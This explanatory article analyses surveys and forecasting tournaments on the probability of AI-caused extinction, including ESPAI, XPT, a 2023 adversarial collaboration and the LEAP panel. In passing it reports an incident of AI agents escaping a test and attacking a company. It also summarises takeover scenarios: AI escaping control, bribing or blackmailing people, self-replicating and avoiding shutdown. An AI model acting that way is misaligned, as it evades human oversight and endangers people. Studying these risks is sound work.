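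The 2023 survey gives a probability of anywhere from 5% to 19% for an outcome on the scale of extinction, depending on the question and the type of average. Across all the question wordings, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and most of the rest didn't put it at zero. Of those who answered the impact question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

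### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people (about 10%) responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The Hungarian news site Portfolio published the fullest press account.

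On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of the three wordings, the mean was 18.2%, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The means don't show that researchers' fear of AI doubled in a year. Weighting the three 2023 means by the number of people who answered each question gives 16.6%, so the combined mean rose by less than two points. The median moved so far because people favour round numbers. Suppose that 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, with many at exactly 5%. The median is 5%. If two in every hundred respondents then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles even though 98% of answers stay the same. Something close to this probably happened, since only 51% of the 2024 answers were at or above 10%.

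According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented in the sample, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the views of people who work for the company leaders. AI Impacts did find in 2023 that the median was at least 5% among respondents in industry as well as those in universities, but "industry" includes many firms that don't build frontier models.

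The twelve interviews with AI company staff that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in September 2026 don't show what a typical engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind believes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, put it at about 50%. According to SMARTmania, Palisade says that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented.

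The answers were also 21 months old when published. They predate events such as the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Another round of the survey could show whether such events have raised researchers' estimates.

### Are the questions leading?

Critics, notably in Scientific American, have objected that the survey's wording leads respondents towards alarming answers. This seems reasonable, since asking for the probability of extinction presents it as a real possibility, and the impact question gives it as the only example of an extremely bad outcome. A respondent who had never thought about extinction might well give a small round number to be polite.

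AI Impacts has several replies to criticism of its survey questions. It tested the questions on people who explained their thinking aloud as they answered. In 2023 it asked half the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. It also asked about the worst outcomes in four ways, which produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. If one phrase were responsible for the result, the other wordings should have shown this.

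All four wordings mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether either feature affects the answers. Asking for a percentage may do so, because members of the public also typically gave the Forecasting Research Institute 5% when it asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' estimates would collapse in the same way. It argues in its FAQ that someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, rather than 5. The public's answer of 5% weakens that argument, but the FAQ contains two better ones. Many researchers answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of those were confused attempts to give a minuscule number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced machines also gave somewhat higher numbers than the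 others. If 5% were just a careless answer, more thought should have lowered it.

These arguments make it unlikely that asking for odds would lower researchers' estimates by six orders of magnitude, but they don't rule out a drop from 5% to 1%. AI Impacts could test this with little extra effort by using the odds format for a random tenth of respondents in its next survey.

### The people who don't answer

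In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't take the survey, and in 2024 about 90% didn't. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how worried the field is, a problem known as non-response bias.

Paul Christiano, the safety researcher, has given an example of how large the effect could be. Suppose that 40% of the people who answer are worried, and that worried researchers are three times as likely to answer as the rest. Write $s$ for the worried share among respondents, $k$ for how many times likelier the worried are to reply, and $p$ for the worried share among everyone invited. Then

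$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $k = 3$, the worried share of the field is $0.4 / (0.4 + 1.8)$, or about 18%. As a check, if 182 of 1,000 invited researchers are worried, and 30% of the worried and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets about 55 replies from worried researchers and 82 from others. The worried then make up 40% of the replies.

If the same threefold difference applied to the 2024 result, the share of AI researchers giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment would fall from 51% to about 26%. Even with a bias that strong, this would be many people, since the field has tens of thousands of members.

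The medians are much more sensitive to differences in response rates. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents to the impact question gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. The true median would be below 5% if these people were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else. With an overall response rate of 15%, that means roughly 17% of them replied, compared with 13% of the others. The 2024 median of 10% is even more sensitive. Because 51% of answers were at or above 10%, the true median would be lower if people who gave those answers were just 5% more likely to reply than everyone else.

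To assess whether a bias of that size is likely, AI Impacts separates people who start the survey and give up from people who never start. It deals convincingly with the first group. About 95% of people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and most questions lost only a few per cent of those who saw them. Even if all these missing people had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

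The evidence about people who never start the survey is indirect. The invitation was vague, so most recipients couldn't have known that extinction would come up. Some could have guessed, since AI Impacts is known for its interest in AI risk and the invitation linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations on her emails, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long associated with warnings about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, but says it wasn't a careful experiment.

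AI safety researchers probably reply to surveys more often than other researchers. The participants whom Grace and colleagues thank by name include Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, both prominent in warning about the dangers of AI. But the sample can't include very many such people, because only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

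AI Impacts' best evidence that fear of AI did not skew the sample comes from respondents who said they had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most. Fear of AI is very unlikely to have motivated them to take the survey, yet their median on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

This makes it hard to believe that a threefold bias explains the 5%, but it doesn't rule out a 1.4-fold bias. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may still find AI momentous and exciting, and may be more likely both to answer a survey on its future and to give weight to extreme outcomes of every kind. Response rates do differ by about this much between groups. In 2023, women replied at only 66% of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, though they were only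 about a tenth of the people invited, so this alone changes little. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, which biases the result in the opposite direction.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link for explaining why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Those two would probably have lowered the average had they taken part. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of emails are too few to show how common this attitude is.

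The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 as the median rose, so a change in who replied could explain part of the small rise in the means. However, AI Impacts notes that the 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 survey and the same median on the impact question.

### Other samples

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems at first to contradict ESPAI. When it asked them in an open question to name their main concern about AI, only about 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is almost certainly the 2025 study by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts describes as 53% larger than its own 2023 round and as having a response rate of 4%. (A rival survey's organisers aren't neutral judges of it, but 4% leaves even more room for non-response bias than 15% does.)

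The two results are compatible, because 3% is a share of people and ESPAI's 5% and 10% are probabilities. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as the main concern, since misinformation is already here and extinction probably won't happen. ESPAI's respondents had the same priorities. In 2024, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In 2023, more than half of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

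The outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of them, or ten people, expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. This figure is the share of researchers who expected that outcome, and it could also be mistaken for the probability of catastrophe. It doesn't show what probability the other 93 would give, and a person who put extinction at 20% could honestly have chosen one of the positive answers.

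In a 2025 study of why experts disagree about AI risk, Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people can control, while those in the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

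Some sceptics might change their minds if they read more, but the link between reading and concern doesn't show that they would. People who already fear AI have more reason to seek out the arguments, and people who find the arguments silly stop reading, so the link would appear even if reading never persuaded anyone. Either persuasion or this self-selection could also explain the slightly higher estimates from ESPAI respondents who have thought a lot about the subject.

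People who work on AI safety full-time give much higher figures. A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders found a median p(doom) of 25% and a mean of 34%. They presumably know the arguments better than almost anyone in ESPAI's sample, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously. But they also chose their careers partly because they thought the danger was large, and people who think it is very small are unlikely to enter the field.

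Career choice also affects ESPAI's sample, in the opposite direction. People convinced that advanced AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it, and may leave machine learning or never enter it. Emailing every author at the six venues can't correct for this, because people outside the field have no recent papers there and aren't invited.

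## Superforecaster tournaments and structured debates

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) so that participants would have to defend their forecasts to people who strongly disagreed, unlike respondents to the AI Impacts survey, who answer alone. The tournament lasted four months and rewarded participants for defending their forecasts well. At the end, the median AI expert still thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. In 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly, to find out why, and their views hardly converged either.

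### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two numbers.) The experts included well-published AI researchers, existential-risk researchers at think tanks, and graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology. The "AI experts" in the results are only some of these 80 experts.

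Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and worked through four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in online teams with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with other experts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly.
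4. Participants read the reasoning of another team and made their final forecasts, which closed on 31 October.

The tournament had 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172, presumably because it treats each deadline as a separate question. Many questions were about the next few years, and the organisers could reward accuracy on those once the outcomes were known. They couldn't do this for extinction by 2100, because a prize paid after that date wouldn't motivate participants. For the long-range questions, they instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. If the experts' median was 3%, a superforecaster who had predicted 3% for them scored better than one who had predicted 10%. The organisers also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

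Predicting other people's answers gives participants a reason to listen to the other side, but it doesn't reward being right about 2100. If everyone shares a mistake, whoever predicts that mistake best wins. People who predict others' answers well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to questions about the end of the century.

### The forecasts for 2100

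Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on the 2023 debate, give the tournament's final medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (at most 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |

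The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause mass death at all. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that superforecasters expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, while AI experts expected one in four. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed, but this fairly small difference accounts for little of the eightfold gap.

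Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for the other extinction risks in the tournament, including nuclear war and pathogens, though the gap was much larger for AI. Part of the AI gap may therefore have causes that aren't specific to AI. People who worry about a danger are more likely to choose to work on it, which probably raises experts' estimates in every field, as it does among AI safety leaders. Studying a danger full-time may also lead people to overrate it.

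### Why four months of argument changed so little

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who methodically adjust their probabilities to the evidence. They think it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when the risk of being embarrassingly wrong was further off. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

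The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of this, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI around 2050 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The worried participants' misjudgment of other people's answers is stronger evidence, because they had every chance to find out what the others thought. But a superforecaster who says 0.38% is equally safe from embarrassment before 2100, so the same mechanism could keep low estimates low.

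It is also unclear how much a perfectly rational participant should have changed their forecast. Going from 0.38% to 3% requires evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't. Arguments on a forum are rarely such strong evidence, since people would make much the same arguments in either case. An argument can still change a rational person's mind by pointing out something they had overlooked, but participants who had already thought about the subject would have overlooked less.

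Rosenberg and colleagues collect simpler explanations from critics of the tournament. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem of the XPT, said that teams commented less and less as it went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If these critics were right, better experts and more time on AI alone should have narrowed the gap.

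### The debate of April and May 2023

The institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, try to state each other's views fairly, and look for evidence that would change their minds. It recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Several of the concerned participants also had good public records on short-range forecasts, so the divide between the groups was not just a difference in forecasting skill.

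The central question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics did assigned reading on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency in three sessions. Pairs of opponents also met by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator.

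| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Lowest and highest at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% and 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% and 55% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived, which is a reason a debate might provide.

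These results don't fit the suspicion that sceptics would worry if only they knew the arguments, a possibility that Field's survey left open. The eleven sceptics learned a great deal and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. In a survey afterwards, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. (Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.)

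The way the organisers chose the participants weakens this evidence. The sceptics had already heard the arguments in a tournament and finished it with forecasts below 1%, so they were unusually likely to be unmoved by further debate. They were also more sceptical than most superforecasters. Their median of 0.10% is about a quarter of the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, even though it covers a slightly broader event. The gap between 0.12% and 20% is therefore between two hand-picked teams and doesn't measure the difference between superforecasters and AI experts in general.

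It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in such projects can often run an experiment to test their theories, which is not possible for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

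### The participants' reasons

The sceptics thought that a long chain of things would have to go wrong. AI would have to become far more capable, acquire goals that call for killing people, escape control, and then reach survivors in remote places, all before 2100. They expected new technology to spread slowly, robots to lag behind software, and people to react once AI began to cause harm. Many also gave little weight to multi-step theoretical arguments without real examples. They typically accepted that instrumental convergence (AIs seeking resources and survival whatever their goals) was possible but saw no proof that it was likely.

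The concerned participants thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required a long chain of events. Someone would have to work out how to align AI, which capable people had been trying to do for years with little success, and then competing developers would have to be careful enough to use the solution. They also expected AI to speed up its own development. They didn't think an AI would need robots to cause a catastrophe, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. It might then kill everyone as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.

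One concerned participant, whom the report calls Teshi, described the sceptics' style of reasoning as "default-success" and his or her own side's as "default-failure". Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If extinction takes five independent steps with a 25% chance each, its probability is

$$0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

If survival takes five independent successes with a 95% chance each, the probability that at least one fails is

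$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

The inputs are invented, but none seems extreme, and the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. Both calculations also wrongly treat the steps as independent. An AI that can escape human control is probably good at other things too, so the later steps towards extinction become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. On the other hand, one safeguard may catch what another misses, so a single failure needn't be fatal.

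The sceptics were concerned about AI despite their low numbers. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

### What might change their minds by 2030

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, short-term questions whose answers would shift people's estimates of the long-term risk. Participants then gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions. For each crux, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

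The question most likely to narrow the gap between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If no group reached that conclusion by the deadline, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%.

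Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose estimates began 22.7 percentage points apart:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

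The gap between them would widen to about 30.3 points if testers found the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they didn't. Combining the pair's two forecasts gives a 22% chance that the testers do. The expected gap is therefore

$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

The best crux in the project would thus be expected to close about one point of a 22.7-point gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which gives a reduction of about 5%.)

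That one point of expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake giving the reassuring result a higher probability than Yael does. Yael's own average expected forecast after the tests is 22.9 (31.5% of 30.5 plus 68.5% of 19.4), the same as before them. A consistent forecaster who expected to move in a known direction would already have moved.

Other questions would change only one side's estimates. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said that their own estimates of the risk had halved, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median XPT superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk at 5% or more. Each side would therefore learn most if people who already agreed with it changed their minds, probably because it would take that as a sign of strong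 new evidence.

Some popular topics of debate were almost useless as cruxes. Average American economic growth of 4% a year up to 2030 would have made no difference to the median member of either group. Growth of more than 15% in the world economy in some year before 2070 did matter to participants, but they disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come.

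### Short-run expectations and deeper disagreements

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single question resolving by 2030 could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement. Short-run expectations as a whole may explain more, because a world with one alarming development is likely to have others, and the participants didn't say how they would react if several surprising things happened together.

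The method also limits how much the sceptics can expect to change their estimates. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone very confident will therefore expect to learn little from almost any single question, even if a few unlikely answers would alarm them.

Longer-run expectations explain more of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that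 still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems.

Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause severe harm in each of three periods. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When severe harm happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
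| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each cell is a separate median, so the columns needn't add up to 100%, and the sceptics' column adds up to about 110%. Even so, the table shows that the two groups disagree much less about whether AI will eventually do terrible harm than about whether it will do so this century, so a question that stops in 2100 makes their disagreement look almost total.

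The groups disagreed about what goals AI would have, as well as about timing. Their median probabilities that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600. Their medians for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

Rosenberg and colleagues think a clash of worldviews underlies this disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species appeared. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. This explanation seems plausible, but the researchers didn't measure worldviews or test how much of the gap they cause. They inferred the importance of worldviews from the participants' comments and from how much disagreement was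 left over. Some of that remaining disagreement could just as well come from expectations about AI that none of the questions captured.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The advantage of these figures is that everyone in each study answered the same defined question, with a date, after thinking about it and reading objections. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says policy debates often assume the risks are big enough to matter without anyone stating a starting number. The tournament supplies some starting numbers, though Karger adds that superforecasters and experts "might both be wrong".

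The time spent on a question seems to affect the answer, and a company leader asked about p(doom) on stage has only a few seconds. The concerned participants spent ten minutes considering two escalating incidents in which AI kills people by 2030. Their median probability of existential catastrophe after such incidents was 37%, well above their starting estimate. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, their median was 17%, which is below that starting estimate. Perhaps they decided that early disasters would frighten people into action.

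But a considered forecast can still be wrong, and there is no way to check these. Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting projects with superforecasters, ran a competition in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. The XPT's questions about 2100 cover a period about 130 times as long. The incentives don't make up for this, because they rewarded agreement with what other people would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The short-range results therefore don't give a simple reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

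The forecasts are also old. The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the adversarial collaboration ended on 31 May 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The publication dates can mislead, because the tournament's journal article and the peer-reviewed version of the debate, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), both came out in 2025. None of the participants had seen the AI systems of 2025 or 2026 when they made their forecasts, though members of the institute's newer panel, LEAP, have. This matters especially for the sceptics, who gave their 0.12% estimate before most of the evidence they were waiting for could have existed. They had said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous AI much more seriously than theory.

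## Expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. In mid-2026 the median LEAP expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In another expert study, also published in mid-2026, the probabilities are much higher, but they are for much smaller disasters.

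### Who sits on LEAP

The institute surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult, so LEAP's experts are more eminent on average than ESPAI's respondents. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI.

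A panel of eminent people can still be unrepresentative. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists of potential experts, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey, a lower rate than ESPAI's. The other experts presumably joined in other ways, for example through recommendations from invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI. People with ties to it made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of top AI labs were under-represented, at 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents.

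Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to the first group's answers and more to the second's, and the results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but weighting can only correct for traits the researchers recorded. The check also covers survey waves about AI's progress, uses and social effects, where ties to effective altruism probably matter less than they do on questions about mass death.

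Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes on each, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Both spent far less time than most XPT participants. As in the XPT, the accuracy prizes can't cover forecasts for 2100.

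### Wave 9 and the chance of a catastrophe

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying before it ends. A catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe only if AI is the direct cause. With a world population of about eight billion, the threshold is roughly 800 million deaths.

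Panelists gave probabilities conditional on how far AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is little more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, its examples of rapid progress included AI that writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. LEAP also has a moderate scenario, but the institute's summary of Wave 9 includes catastrophe figures only for slow and rapid progress.

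| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The summary gives these medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still estimate a much lower risk of mass death than experts do, as they did in the XPT.

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 up to 2030 and by five over the longer periods. It has a much smaller effect on some other harms. The median expert expects the FBI to receive reports of $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid, 52% more than the $46 billion expected if it is slow. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because society has less time to adapt.

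Under rapid progress, only one of the ten percentage points of risk falls before 2030. Four fall between 2030 and 2050, or 0.2 points a year, and five between 2050 and 2100, or 0.1 points a year. (Like the ratios of XPT medians, these differences are only a rough guide.) Half of the risk comes more than 20 years after AI has overtaken the best humans, so the experts apparently don't see the arrival of very powerful AI as a single test that humanity passes or fails within a few years.

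The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. These shares depend partly on how experts classify causes. If AI helps someone design a pathogen, one expert may call the result an AI catastrophe and another a biological one. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every path to catastrophe, while those who gave it a small share considered nuclear war or a pandemic a substantial danger even without AI.

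Experts also disagreed about whether AI would ever kill as many as 10% of people, because some expected earlier disasters to prompt protective rules in time. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models.

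The catastrophe question counts only deaths, so it leaves out disempowerment and the kind of tyranny Altman described unless they also kill people on a huge scale. On the Wave 9 question closest to these outcomes, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance, under rapid progress, that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. Democracies can recover, so this isn't a probability of permanent disempowerment.

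### Superforecasters and smaller disasters

Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller event, AI killing at least 50 people or causing at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public, so superforecasters don't give lower probabilities for every AI risk.

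The low threshold probably explains much of this. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the question allows almost 25 years for AI to cause something comparable. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. None of these requires an AI with harmful goals. A superforecaster can think such incidents are nearly inevitable and still expect people to respond before anything kills hundreds of millions, as many sceptics in the 2023 debate expected.

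Members of the public gave this modest event half the probability that superforecasters did. But when the institute asked a public sample for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was 5%, more than ten times the XPT superforecasters' median. Superforecasters' estimates fall much more steeply than the public's as the disaster gets bigger. This may be because superforecasters think harder about the number of deaths in the question, but they could also be too confident that small disasters will stay small.

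Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

### Slower progress than the leaders expect

LEAP's median expert expects AI to advance more slowly than several company leaders have predicted. In December 2024, Musk put the chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. In January 2025, Amodei forecast systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute compares these remarks with its panel's forecasts and dates the leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI to 2026–2029. However, the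 institute also quotes Hassabis, whose August 2025 forecast of AGI in perhaps five to ten years falls outside that range, in 2030 at the earliest.

The institute first supported the comparison by reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's progress, rather than the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% for "rapid" if they expect 23% of their colleagues to choose it.

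Let $r$ be the probability that progress really is rapid. Let $a$ be the share of panelists who would then choose "rapid", and $b$ the share who would choose it even if progress were slower. The share that a panelist should expect is

$$ra + (1-r)b$$

If everyone will judge correctly, $a$ is 100%, $b$ is zero, and an answer of 23% means a 23% chance of rapid progress. To take two invented examples, the same answer means about 19% if $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 10%, and about 33% if $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 5%. The wording therefore makes the probability uncertain, and it could be higher or lower than 23%. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report and launch post after the criticism.

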